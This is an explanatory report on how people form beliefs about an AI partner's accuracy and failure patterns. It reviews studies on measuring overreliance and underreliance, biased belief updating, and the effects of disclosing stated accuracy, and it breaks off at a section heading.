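# Telling people how an AI partner behaves: explanation and disclosure methods that correct false assumptions

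## What an AI partner's behavioural characteristics are and how reliance on it is measured

An AI partner is an AI system whose answers or actions a person combines with their own to do a task. For example, doctors use such systems to diagnose prostate cancer, and child welfare hotline staff use them to screen calls. Usually the AI recommends and the person decides, so the person can err by accepting a bad recommendation or rejecting a good one.

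Which mistake people make depends a good deal on their mental model of the AI, meaning their beliefs about how it behaves and when it succeeds or fails. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, give three reasons why these beliefs can easily be wrong. Users cannot see how a modern AI model arrives at an output. The same model can respond differently to two inputs that look alike to a person. People also tend to expect an AI to behave as another human would, so its failures surprise them.

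Users who are told nothing about an AI system form a mental model of it from the answers they happen to see. Developers can instead show them the system's accuracy, its confidence in each answer, signs of inconsistency, descriptions of known failures, selected examples of its behaviour, or explanations of its outputs. To find out whether this information helps, researchers need terms to describe the AI's behaviour and a way to measure what users do with its advice.

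### What there is to know about an AI partner

The simplest characteristic is overall accuracy, the share of cases the AI gets right. Users learn about it from stated accuracy, the success rate developers give them, and observed accuracy, the success rate they see while using the system. The two can differ by chance alone. For example, an AI with a stated accuracy of 90% will occasionally get three of a user's first ten cases wrong.

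Two systems with the same overall accuracy can fail on quite different kinds of cases, so accuracy on each kind matters too. The error boundary separates the inputs an AI handles correctly from those it gets wrong. A behaviour description is a short statement of how the AI performs on a specific kind of case. Cabrera and colleagues give the example of a spam filter that wrongly flags marketing emails 53% of the time. Users may see these descriptions while they work or during onboarding, the instruction and practice they receive before they begin.

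Knowing about an AI partner's errors is useful only if they follow a pattern. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, distinguish systematic errors, which a person might learn to recognise, from random ones, which nobody can. If every error is random, users can do no better than always follow whichever is right more often, themselves or the AI.

Confidence is the AI's own estimate of how likely a particular answer is to be right. Calibration is how closely these estimates match the AI's actual accuracy. When a well-calibrated system gives a set of answers 80% confidence, about 80% of them are correct. Consistency is how far the AI behaves the same way on repeated, similar or later inputs. A consistent AI can make the same mistakes repeatedly, but what a user has learned about its behaviour still applies unless an update to the model changes it.

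Agents take a series of actions rather than give single answers, so users also need to know their strategy, such as whether a driving agent overtakes slow traffic or hangs back. A policy summary shows how an agent generally acts, through either a text or a small selection of situations and the agent's actions in them.

Cabrera and colleagues distinguish explaining why an AI produced an output from describing what outputs it tends to produce. For example, software might explain why a classifier labelled a hotel review fake by highlighting the words that pushed it towards that label, while a note that the classifier often misjudges very short reviews would describe its behaviour. This report treats both as ways to correct a mental model. They overlap in practice, since a user who sees enough highlighted words may work out the classifier's pattern of behaviour unaided. Simulatability, how well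 an observer can predict the AI's output on a new input, is a direct test of whether an explanation has had that effect.

### Reliance and its two errors

Reliance is a behaviour. People rely on an AI appropriately when they follow it when it is right and override it when it is wrong. Overreliance is accepting wrong output, and underreliance is rejecting correct output.

Most human-AI teams are meant to achieve complementarity, which means that the person and the AI perform better together than either does alone. Schemmer and colleagues make this the test of appropriate reliance, so any pattern of following and overriding the AI's advice qualifies if the team outperforms both members. The case-by-case definition is more useful for judging disclosure methods, because a team can pass this test while the person still accepts a lot of bad advice.

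### Answer, see the advice, answer again

Agreement with an AI is weak evidence of reliance. If a person and an AI both judge a review to be fake, the person may have followed the AI or reached the same view without it. Researchers address this with a two-stage experiment borrowed from older work on how people take advice from other people. The participant answers alone, sees the AI's answer, and then answers again.

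In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, 200 online participants each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. The AI was 86% accurate in general, but the researchers chose reviews so that it was right on exactly half, which gave them many cases of bad advice to study. One group saw only the AI's verdict, while the other also saw highlights on the words that had influenced it. Participants received no feedback during the 16 main cases.

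From the cases where the first answer and the advice differ, the researchers compute two ratios:

- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person was wrong and the AI right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the person was right and the AI wrong, the share in which the person held firm.

Subtracting each from 100% gives an underreliance rate and an overreliance rate. Here is an invented example with 20 yes-or-no decisions.

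| First answer | AI's answer | Cases | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Right | Wrong | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| **Total** | | **20** | **14** | **6** |

The person switched to the AI's answer in 2 of the 4 cases where it was wrong, an overreliance rate of 50%, and rejected correct advice in 2 of 6, an underreliance rate of 33%. Alone, the person would have scored 12 out of 20 (60%) and the AI 14 out of 20 (70%). The team also scored 14, which beat the person but only matched the AI, so there was no complementarity. To beat the AI, a person has to override more wrong recommendations than right ones, and this person overrode two of each.

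In the real experiment, participants who saw only the verdict had an underreliance rate of about 70% and an overreliance rate of 28%. Highlighting words reduced underreliance to 61%, a borderline statistically significant difference, and left overreliance roughly unchanged at 31%. Neither group achieved complementarity. The task is very hard for people, whose unaided accuracy was about 55%, so they had little knowledge to check the advice against.

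With this design, someone who has already committed to an answer may cling to it, and Schemmer and colleagues suspect that this helped to produce the high underreliance they found. The design also differs from many real tools, which show the AI's answer straight away. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) therefore analyses one-stage decisions instead, although these don't show what the person would have answered alone.

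### Why trust ratings cannot stand in for behaviour

Differences in reliance may not show up in trust ratings, though ratings are much easier to collect. Trust is an attitude, and what people do also depends on time pressure, the stakes and their confidence in their own judgement. In the hotel-review experiment, average trust was practically identical in the two groups (4.45 and 4.40 on a seven-point scale), although one group followed correct advice noticeably more often.

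The gap between how people rate an assistant and how much they rely on it can be far wider. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants rated an unhelpful assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability but still followed its advice on 61% of the final trials. When participants received no feedback, their reliance did not vary with the assistant's quality, though their ratings still did to some extent. In interviews and think-aloud sessions for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students listed hallucinations and weak mathematics as reasons to distrust AI but still relied on it heavily.

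Trust is still relevant to reliance. Participants in the hotel-review experiment who trusted the AI more followed more of its advice, both right and wrong. In a fact-checking experiment, *Show me the evidence* (2026), trust correlated moderately with following the AI (r = 0.425), accounting for about 18% of the variation. Within three of the experiment's individual conditions, however, the correlation was negative, clearly so in two. Users might take in a disclosure and revise their opinion of the AI without changing how they use it, which only a record of their decisions would reveal.

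### How studies differ

Researchers who do record decisions count them in different ways. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance objectively and found three competing views. Ten studies use what the reviewers call the traditional view, which considers only the AI's answer and the final answer. Ten use the two-stage ratios above. The other two classify reliance by whether the AI's influence on the person was beneficial or detrimental. Under their scheme, abandoning a wrong answer for the AI's correct one counts as "beneficial over-reliance", which most other researchers would call appropriate reliance.

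The choice of formula changes the overreliance rate even when the person and the decisions are the same. In the 20 decisions above, the AI was wrong six times and the person ended up with its wrong answer in four of them, so the traditional overreliance rate is 67%. The two-stage rate is 50%, because it leaves out the two cases where the person had already made the same mistake on their own. A formula that Raees and Papangelis list divides by all ten initial disagreements and gives 20%. Overreliance figures from different papers therefore can't be compared until the reader has checked their denominators.

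A single combined score can also be misleading, because when an AI is right most of the time, anything that makes people follow it more will raise the score. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised an overall appropriate-reliance score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%), and there was no evidence that explanations helped them tell good advice from bad.

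The 22 studies share some weaknesses. Twenty tested lay people, mostly crowdworkers, and seven used a simulated AI. Most examined one-off encounters, though reliance may well change as people gain experience. Nearly all involved tasks with a fixed correct answer.

That last feature does not fit language models well. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that a conversation has no distinct moment of advice, and that a user may keep one paragraph of a reply, rewrite another and adopt the framing of a third. For numerical estimates, weight of advice measures the degree of reliance. Someone who moves from 100 to 150 after the AI suggests 200 has moved half the distance, which is a weight of 0.5. For prose, Ibrahim and colleagues propose comparing drafts before and after the AI's contribution, or checking whether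 users reached their goal. Evidence from classification tasks can be applied to chatbots only with some caution.

### Following too often, or in the wrong cases

An overreliance rate also combines two errors. A person may follow the AI too often overall, or may follow it about as often as they should but on the wrong occasions. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates the two by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, the person's first answer and the AI's answer, and makes the best possible choice between the two answers.

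The calculation uses four scores. The baseline is the better of the person alone and the AI alone. The benchmark, R, is what the ideal decision-maker would score. B is what the person actually scored. The remaining score, Rm, belongs to an ideal decision-maker who must follow the AI exactly as often as the person did when the two disagreed, but who chooses the best cases in which to do so. With Δ for the distance from baseline to benchmark:

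- Reliance loss = (R − Rm) / Δ
- Discrimination loss = (Rm − B) / Δ

In the 20 decisions, the baseline is the AI's score of 70%. If the cases contain enough clues for an ideal decision-maker to settle all ten disagreements correctly, R is 18 out of 20, or 90%. The AI was right in six of the ten disagreements, and the person sided with it in six, so they relied on it the right number of times. Rm is therefore also 90%, and reliance loss is zero. The person still scored only 70%, so discrimination loss is 100%. Someone who always follows the AI also scores 70%, but their Rm is 70% too, so the whole loss is reliance loss.

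Guo and colleagues suggest different remedies for these failings. If people misjudge how good the AI is in general, telling them its accuracy may help. If they cannot tell its good advice from its bad, they need information about which cases it gets right. Changing how much they rely on the AI without that information can even make their decisions less accurate. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that someone who follows a 70%-accurate AI on 70% of yes-or-no cases and overrides it on the rest, with no ability to spot its errors, would be right 58% of the time on average (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), compared with 70% if they always followed it.

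This distinction changes how we interpret older results. In a 2021 experiment with law-school admission questions, Gagan Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had failed to help because people over-relied on the AI. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that participants did follow the AI more than was ideal, but that nearly all their loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions. They also reanalysed an experiment on predicting re-arrest, where participants who answered before seeing the advice, as in the two-stage design, had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Answering first seems to make people less inclined to follow an AI too much, without making them better at judging when to follow it.

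The benchmark is hard to estimate in practice. When every case is unique, as with written reviews, researchers can only set upper and lower bounds on what an ideal decision-maker could have known, and the upper bound relies on hindsight. The framework also assumes a choice between two answers, which rules out compromises. It does not separate two possible sources of discrimination loss, misjudging the AI's chance of being right and misjudging one's own. Someone who knows exactly where an AI fails may still override it because they are too confident in their own answer, and more information about the AI will not correct that overconfidence.

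## How people draw wrong conclusions from a few observations

Users who judge an AI partner only by the answers they happen to see have usually seen too few to know much about how it behaves. People also misread the evidence they have, and more experience corrects their mistakes only slowly.

### What five correct answers are worth

Suppose an AI answers a user's first five questions correctly. An AI that is right only 55% of the time would do this about once in 20 attempts (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05), and statisticians usually rule out a possibility only if it would produce the observed result less than once in 20 attempts. Five correct answers out of five are therefore compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 55% to 100%. To rule out any accuracy below 90% by the same standard, the user would have to see 29 correct answers in a row.

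The user still needs a best estimate. Bayes' rule is the standard method for combining new evidence with what someone believed before. With a uniform prior, which treats every accuracy from 0% to 100% as equally likely at the start, the rule reduces to a simple formula:

estimated accuracy = (correct answers + 1) / (answers seen + 2)

This gives 50% before the first answer and 86% (6/7) after five correct ones. Someone who adjusts only half as much after each answer, as people tend to, reaches 68%.

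| Correct answers in a row | Lowest accuracy not ruled out | Estimate under Bayes' rule | Estimate at half the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 67% | 58% |
| 5 | 55% | 86% | 68% |
| 10 | 74% | 92% | 71% |
| 20 | 86% | 95% | 73% |

When an AI has done well so far, a mistake should change the estimate of its accuracy more than another success does. After five correct answers, a sixth raises the estimate from 86% to 88%, while a wrong answer lowers it to 75%. If the AI's accuracy is stable, the order of the answers makes no difference, so one error in six gives an estimate of 75% whether it comes first or last.

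Real users are often worse off than this arithmetic suggests, because they may not be able to tell a right answer from a wrong one, and their first questions may not be typical of later ones. They need to know where the AI fails as well as how often. A user who sees twenty answers spread evenly over four kinds of question sees only five of each, so their estimate of the AI's accuracy on each kind is as uncertain as in the example above. If the errors are random, there is no pattern to find, however long the user watches.

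### Updating too little and carrying beliefs between tasks

The half rate in the table comes from *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), an experiment in which 240 people used the same multipurpose AI assistant to spot grammar errors, plan a day's travel and answer questions about pictures. The researchers scripted the AI's answers to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures, and they varied the order of the tasks. Each participant completed ten trials per task, for 7,200 trials in all. On each trial, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, saw the correct answer, and then estimated the AI's chance of being right next time.

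How far people ought to move depends on how firmly they held their first belief. The researchers therefore asked participants before each task what they would think if the AI's next answer were correct, and what they would think if it were wrong. A big difference between the two indicates a weakly held belief. From these replies they calculated n, the number of imagined earlier answers that the belief was worth, and then the size of each Bayesian step:

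step = (outcome − previous Bayesian estimate) / (n + answers seen so far)

The outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and a uniform prior corresponds to an n of 2. Participants moved in the right direction but covered only 52% of the distance. That figure comes from only 3,430 updates because many replies to the hypothetical questions failed a consistency check. Looser rules for including data gave similar figures of 47% to 49%.

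With a uniform prior, Bayes' rule would estimate the 90% AI's accuracy at 83% after ten typical trials and the 30% AI's at 33%. Someone who moved only half as far from the initial 50% would estimate 67% and 42%. They would underrate the strong system and overrate the weak one, so the same habit can produce underreliance in one task and overreliance in another. The Bayesian figures already allow for the small sample, so having seen few answers doesn't justify the extra caution.

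Participants also carried their opinion of the AI from one task into the next. Those who finished a task 10 points more optimistic about the AI started the next one about 3 points more optimistic. A simpler analysis gave 4.3 points, but it does not separate the effect of the previous task from some people's tendency to be optimistic throughout. The AI's actual accuracy in the previous task made no further difference once the analysis accounted for participants' beliefs.

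Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset between tasks as the rational benchmark, which is debatable. It was the same AI each time, and someone who had not seen the script might reasonably guess that a system good at one task would be good at another. In this experiment the guess was wrong, and participants could not know that until they saw the AI fail. If they had been given an accuracy figure for each task, they would have known at the start.

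People also start with very different expectations. Each extra point on a five-point scale of general willingness to trust automation went with a first estimate 8.4 points higher, and people who knew more about AI were also more optimistic. Two users could therefore watch the same ten answers and form quite different opinions.

These beliefs affected whether participants handed a question to the AI. Among people equally confident in their own ability, believing the AI was 10 points more accurate raised the odds of doing so by about 21%. Among people with the same belief about the AI, being 10 points more confident in themselves lowered the odds by about 14%.

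### Assuming one general ability

People tend to assume that an AI has a single general ability, and if it did, carrying a belief about it from task to task would make sense. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) gave 203 people 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and maths. After each set, participants estimated their own score and the score of a partner, either an "AI system" or another person. The researchers chose AI models that were about as accurate as the human partners on each topic, so any difference between the estimates for AI and human partners came from what people expected of an AI. Two-thirds of participants then saw the true scores.

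Participants who never saw the scores thought the AI scored 3 points higher than they did, out of 12, and that other people scored only 0.8 points higher. Feedback made the estimates more accurate over the first four to six sets, after which they changed slowly. After all 16 sets, participants still rated the more accurate AI partners about 0.6 points above equally accurate human partners. For the less accurate partners, the gap was 0.2 points.

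The researchers used item response theory, a method from educational testing, to find out what sort of ability people had in mind. It treats a score as depending on ability minus the difficulty of the questions. One version of their model assumed that each participant credited the partner with a single ability, and another allowed a separate ability for each topic. The second version predicted later estimates better, so people did notice that the AI was stronger on some topics than others. But they expected its abilities to be much more strongly correlated across topics than another person's, even though the true correlations were similar.

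This misled participants who had the less accurate AI partners. In the first round, they underestimated the AI's scores on maths and video games. When they learned that the AI was worse overall than they had expected, they lowered their estimates for all four topics, including the two that were already too low. In the last round, their estimates were still much closer together than the true scores. By then they had received feedback on up to 192 answers, 48 on each topic, so a shortage of evidence does not explain the mistake.

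Kelly and colleagues ran the experiment in January 2023 with now very old language models, and few of their participants could have had much experience with chatbots. Their accuracy estimates may not apply to current users. The finding that people form one overall impression has held up better, since Biswas and colleagues found a carry-over that is much the same effect.

### Generalising from one question to another

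When users decide whether to give an AI a question, they have to generalise from questions it has already answered. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) describes this with a human generalization function, b(x | x′, f), which is the probability a person assigns to model f answering question x correctly after seeing its answer to question x′.

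To measure it, they asked people how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its response to a different question, and asked again about the first question. They collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 tasks, which ranged from law and literature to logic puzzles.

For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their beliefs at all. The researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would change people's beliefs. Given one pair that did and one that did not, BERT would rank the first higher about 81% of the time.

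BERT predicted a 46% chance that people would change their minds after a wrong answer, compared with 32% after a right one. For example, when an AI correctly answers a basic question about colour, this does little to convince people that it can do advanced chemistry. If it gets the colour question wrong, they are more likely to revise their view of its chemistry. People reason about each other in this way, and it works well enough when someone who can do hard things can also do easy ones, but language models often fail at easy tasks even when they can do hard ones.

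#### Why a better model can do worse

People choose what to use an AI for on the basis of these beliefs. An AI's success in practice therefore depends on their choices as well as on its ability, which Vafa and colleagues express as:

human-deployed performance = Σ h(x | f) · t(x, f(x))

Here t is 1 if model f answers question x correctly and 0 otherwise, and h is the share of the model's work that consists of question x. Unlike in a benchmark, where the mix of questions is fixed, the mix varies with the model because people's opinion of a model affects what work they give it.

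Their example compares two models that both answer every arithmetic question correctly. Users realise that the weaker model can do nothing else and give it only arithmetic. The stronger one can also do multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus. Users see it succeed at something advanced, conclude that it is good at maths in general, and give it all three kinds of question. If they ask equal numbers of each, it answers 67% correctly, while the weaker model answers 100% of the questions it is given correctly.

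Whether users are worse off with the stronger model depends on how much harm wrong answers do. With 100 questions of each kind, the weaker model gives them 100 correct answers and no wrong ones, while the stronger one gives them 200 correct answers and 100 wrong ones. Despite the misjudgement, the stronger model is still the better choice if a wrong answer does less harm than a right answer does good, and the weaker model is better if it does more.

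Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight real models, including GPT-4. They scored how well people's beliefs, as predicted by BERT, matched each model's actual answers:

score = y · b + α · (1 − y) · (1 − b)

Here b is the predicted belief that the model will be right, y is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and α is the weight given to wrong answers. A user will use the model only if their belief is at least α / (1 + α), so a higher α represents a more cautious user. The threshold is 50% when α is 1 and 99% when α is 99.

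At the 50% threshold, GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models (0.569 after adjustment to a scale from 0 to 1). At 99% it had the worst, 0.379, while Alpaca, a far smaller and weaker model, scored 0.392. The researchers conclude that large models can give people false confidence. But the evidence for this reversal is thin, because the gap at 99% is tiny, it comes from 500 sampled pairs of questions, and nobody in the study gave work to the models.

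In one example, Llama-2 70B correctly calculated an economic quantity from income and spending figures but then failed at basic arithmetic. In another, it kept track of which position each player held in a football match but then got a nearly identical problem wrong. In both cases, people who saw the correct answer became more confident that the model would get the other question right.

These models date from around 2023, and later ones make far fewer such elementary mistakes, so the ranking is now only of historical interest. Vafa and colleagues also expect people to generalise differently as they get to know language models better. In the more recent experiments with scripted AI, the researchers decided in advance where the AI would fail, so the results do not show how well current models' abilities match what people expect.

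### The order and severity of errors

If an AI's accuracy is stable, one mistake in 14 answers is equally strong evidence about that accuracy whenever it occurs. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, tested whether people see it that way. They asked 364 participants to imagine working as military security operators or social media moderators, and showed them an AI's classifications of 14 images. Most participants saw one false alarm, either minor or serious, at the beginning, at the end or at a random point. The rest saw no mistakes.

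Trust was lowest after a serious error at the end, averaging 2.72 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.35 after a minor error at the end. A serious final error lowered trust significantly in several comparisons with other groups in the military setting, but no groups differed significantly in the social media setting. The 16 groups had only about 23 people each. When the researchers excluded participants who saw no errors, the combined effect of timing and severity was no longer significant (p = 0.08).

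People can reasonably trust an AI less after a serious error, because the severity of its mistakes matters as well as their number. One participant wrote that the AI had made only one mistake, "but it was a really big one". The effect of timing on trust is harder to justify. Freel and colleagues point out that a company could exploit it by arranging a demonstration to end with a run of successes.

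Their results suggest that people give too much weight to what they saw last, but other experiments have found that first impressions have more influence. In *On the Importance of User Backgrounds and Impressions*, Nourani, Roy and colleagues asked 110 students to use an AI video search tool to check whether a kitchen's staff were following its rules. The AI was good at recognising some things, such as carrots, and bad at others, such as pineapples. All the students checked the same rules, but half began with rules that showed the AI's strengths and half with rules that showed its weaknesses.

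Students who saw the AI's strengths first got more of the rules wrong, probably because they relied on the AI too much. Those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer mistakes but underestimated its accuracy on the things it was good at. A designer therefore cannot solve both problems simply by choosing which to show first. Explanations of the AI's answers did not remove the effect of the order.

First impressions of an AI may matter only to people who can spot its errors. In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, Nourani, King and Ragan (2020) showed 111 people 40 pictures of insects and spiders with an AI's labels, 19 right and 21 wrong. One group saw all the correct labels first and the other saw all the wrong ones first. Nobody told participants which labels were correct, but about half had studied entomology.

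Among those with this training, people who saw the correct labels first began with high trust and lowered it as the mistakes appeared. Those who saw the wrong labels first began with low trust, and their trust mostly stayed low even though every later label was correct. Only 8 of these 27 people said their trust had risen at all, and one explained that the early misidentifications had been "too scandalous".

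Some of this difference is reasonable, because until the last picture, people who saw the correct labels first had always seen the AI get a larger share of pictures right than the other group had. The comparison is fairer at the end, when everyone had seen the same 40 pictures. Even then, the trained participants who had seen the correct labels first gave a significantly higher estimate of the AI's accuracy. On a final trust questionnaire, which the novices also answered, the effect of order fell just short of significance (p = 0.055).

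Novices trusted the AI and overestimated its accuracy whichever order they saw. They could not recognise most of its mistakes, so a run of wrong answers looked to them much like a run of right ones. Seeing more answers will not help such users judge the AI's accuracy unless somebody tells them which answers are correct.

The largest of these studies found little effect of order. Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, ran two experiments with 713 people in total. Participants had six seconds to confirm or move a box that an AI had drawn to mark a face in a blurred photograph. In the first experiment, the AI placed the box correctly in 60% of 40 photographs. For some participants its accuracy rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second, for others it fell from 80% to 40%, and for the rest it stayed level.

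The order in which participants saw the AI's errors mattered only when the face was hard to find and the AI's box was wrong. On these photographs, participants who had seen most of the errors early had final boxes that overlapped with the AI's by 19% on average, compared with 24% in the other two groups. Seeing errors early made people slightly less inclined to accept bad advice that was hard to check. The three groups gave almost identical ratings of the AI's accuracy and trustworthiness.

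In the first session of the second experiment, the AI was right 40%, 60% or 80% of the time. The researchers then told participants that the AI had been updated, and everyone went through the same second session, in which it was right 60% of the time. The AI's accuracy in the first session had no effect on how much people agreed with it in the second, or on how they rated it afterwards. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people may reset their expectations when they hear about an update.

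This result seems to conflict with the carry-over between tasks that Biswas and colleagues found, but the two experiments measured different things. Biswas and colleagues recorded people's beliefs before the first trial of a new task. Pesenti and colleagues averaged results over 40 new photographs, during which an old impression could have faded. An announced update, unlike a change of task, also gives people a reason to form a new impression of the AI.

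Differences in how much the AI's performance changed between early and late trials may explain much of the remaining disagreement. In the insect experiment, the AI went from entirely right to entirely wrong or the reverse, a far larger change than one between 40% and 80%. Freel and colleagues asked for trust ratings straight after the final image, when a serious error was fresh in people's minds. Order can distort people's judgement of an AI, but the evidence does not support a general rule that either first or last impressions have more influence.

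### Errors on easy tasks and hard tasks

People also commonly believe that an AI loses more credibility by failing at an easy task than by failing at a hard one. A person who cannot add 7 and 5 presumably cannot do calculus either, but failing at calculus is no reason to doubt that someone can add. If people apply this logic to AI systems, they will underrate a system that does difficult work well but gets some simple questions wrong.

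*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by Raphaël Raux and Bnaya Dreyfuss and by Andrea Papenmeier and colleagues. In both sets of experiments, people rated an AI as less accurate after it made errors on easy tasks than after it made errors on hard ones.

Anthis and colleagues tested whether such errors also make people less willing to use the AI. They showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written prompt. The tool failed one, three or five times, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success. A random draw set the price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid it and used the tool. Under these rules, participants do best to bid what they think using the tool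 is worth, so someone who expects the tool to succeed half the time should bid $0.25.

Participants bid less after seeing more errors, averaging $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. These bids imply success rates of 54%, 48% and 42%, a far narrower range than the 90%, 70% and 50% that participants had just seen. This fits the finding that people update too little, but some participants may also have bid low because they dislike gambling, or because they had to write their own prompts for the new diagrams and doubted their own skill as well as the tool.

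Bids averaged $0.23 after errors on easy diagrams and $0.25 after errors on hard ones, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.161). There could still be a true difference of two or three cents, which is about as much as two additional errors lowered the bids.

After errors on easy diagrams, participants' ratings of how useful AI would be to them compared less favourably with their initial ratings than they did after errors on hard diagrams (p = 0.036). This partly reconciles the results with those of the earlier experiments, which also asked people what they thought of the AI. Errors on easy tasks seem to lower people's opinion of an AI but have little effect on how much they will pay for it. People who rarely read or watch anything about AI may be an exception. In that group, those who saw five errors on easy diagrams bid significantly less than those who saw five on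 hard ones, but the researchers found this in an exploratory analysis and had not predicted it.

Anthis and colleagues explain their result by distinguishing two features of an AI's pattern of successes and failures:

- Alignment is how well the pattern matches what the user already expected.
- Clarity is how certain the user is about what the AI can and cannot do.

A calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and cannot hold a conversation. No person has that mix of abilities, but people expect it of a calculator and know what to use one for, so it has both alignment and clarity. Alignment makes clarity easier to achieve because users who already have roughly the right idea need fewer examples. But people can also get used to a strange pattern if it is easy to notice.

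In the diagram experiment, both patterns were easy to notice because in each, all the errors were at one end of the difficulty range, and participants saw the diagrams roughly in order of difficulty. Failing on easy diagrams was probably the more surprising pattern, but it was no harder to learn. The researchers predict that errors with no visible pattern would put people off more than errors in unexpected places, but they have not tested this.

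The average bid also doesn't show whether participants learned the pattern. Someone who understood that the tool failed on simple diagrams should bid less for those and more for complex ones, but their average could be the same as that of someone who had only counted the errors and would bid the same for every diagram. In Guo and colleagues' terms, these two people rely on the AI to a similar extent overall, but only the one who understood the pattern can tell when to rely on it.

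## Stating the AI's overall accuracy

Developers can spare users some of this guesswork by telling them how often the AI is right. They measure this by running the AI on a test set, a collection of cases with known answers that it was not trained on, and counting how many it gets right. An AI that answers 450 of 500 test cases correctly has a stated accuracy of 90%. With 500 cases, chance alone could make that figure wrong by two or three percentage points, a much smaller error than a user could expect when estimating accuracy from the first ten or twenty answers.

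### What a user can do with one number

Stated accuracy helps people decide whether to follow the AI at all, provided they have some idea of their own accuracy. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time and the person 75%. If the person accepts the AI's answer on a randomly chosen share of cases, f, and uses their own answer on the rest, together they will achieve:

accuracy = f × 0.90 + (1 − f) × 0.75

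If an AI is right 90% of the time and a person working alone is right 75% of the time, a person who always follows the AI will be right 90% of the time. Following it on a random 80% of cases lowers the person's accuracy to 87%, and following it on a random half lowers it to 82.5%. Accuracy falls because the person is more likely than the AI to be wrong on a case picked at random, even though it may feel prudent to occasionally ignore an AI that is wrong one time in ten.

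To be right more than 90% of the time, the person would have to know which of the AI's answers to reject. About 10 of every 100 will be wrong, but the 90% figure doesn't show which ones. The best way to use the figure is therefore to follow the AI every time, which means accepting all of its wrong answers, an overreliance rate of 100%.

A single percentage also doesn't distinguish between types of error. If 95% of travellers at a border carry their own passport, a system that approves everyone is 95% accurate but never catches an impostor.

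### Whether people act on the figure

*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) reports three experiments that tested whether stating a model's accuracy changes what people do. Participants read about someone who had been on a speed date and predicted whether that person wanted to see their date again. They then saw an AI model's prediction and could change their answer.

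In the first experiment, 1,994 people each made 40 predictions. Some saw no accuracy figure, while others read that the model had been right on 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of a large set of earlier cases. Everyone saw the same predictions from the model. To avoid lying to anyone, the researchers built four models that had these accuracies on 500 test cases but gave identical answers on the 40 cases in the experiment.

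People who saw a stated accuracy of 90% or 95% followed the model more often than the others did. A later paper by He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, reports that they agreed with the model about 80% of the time, compared with about 75% for people who saw a lower figure or none. A bonus of $0.10 for each correct answer made no significant difference.

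A person who agrees with an AI on 80% of cases relies on it less than it seems. The 75%-accurate person in the example above would agree with the 90%-accurate AI on 70% of yes-or-no questions without seeing its answers, if their errors are unrelated (0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25). To reach 80% agreement, the person would need to defer to the AI on only a third of cases, which would raise their accuracy from 75% to only 80%.

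People may also respond to the mere presence of an accuracy figure. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2019) asked online workers to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, with 80 people in each group. Workers without help were right 51% of the time, about the same as guessing. Those who saw the AI's verdicts were right 61.9% of the time, and those who were also told, truthfully, that the AI was about 87% accurate were right 74.6% of the time. The task was unusually favourable to disclosure, because people who can only guess lose no accuracy by following an AI that is better than chance.

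Lai and Tan then told other groups, falsely, that the same AI was 70%, 60% or 50% accurate. Even people who saw the 50% figure followed the AI significantly more often than people who saw no figure, though random guessing between the two answers would be just as accurate. When the researchers added that 50% meant "correct 5 out of 10 times", people followed the AI about 10% less, and the difference from those who saw no figure was no longer significant.

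Lai and Tan attribute the effect to people finding percentages hard to interpret. Another possibility is that any technical detail makes an AI look more credible, since highlighting random words in the reviews also made people follow it more. Yin and colleagues saw no such effect from a stated accuracy of 60%, so the effect may depend on the task. Adding a count to the percentage takes little effort and seems worth doing for a weak system, but Lai and Tan did not test whether it helps people respond to a high accuracy figure.

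### Stated accuracy and the AI's recent record

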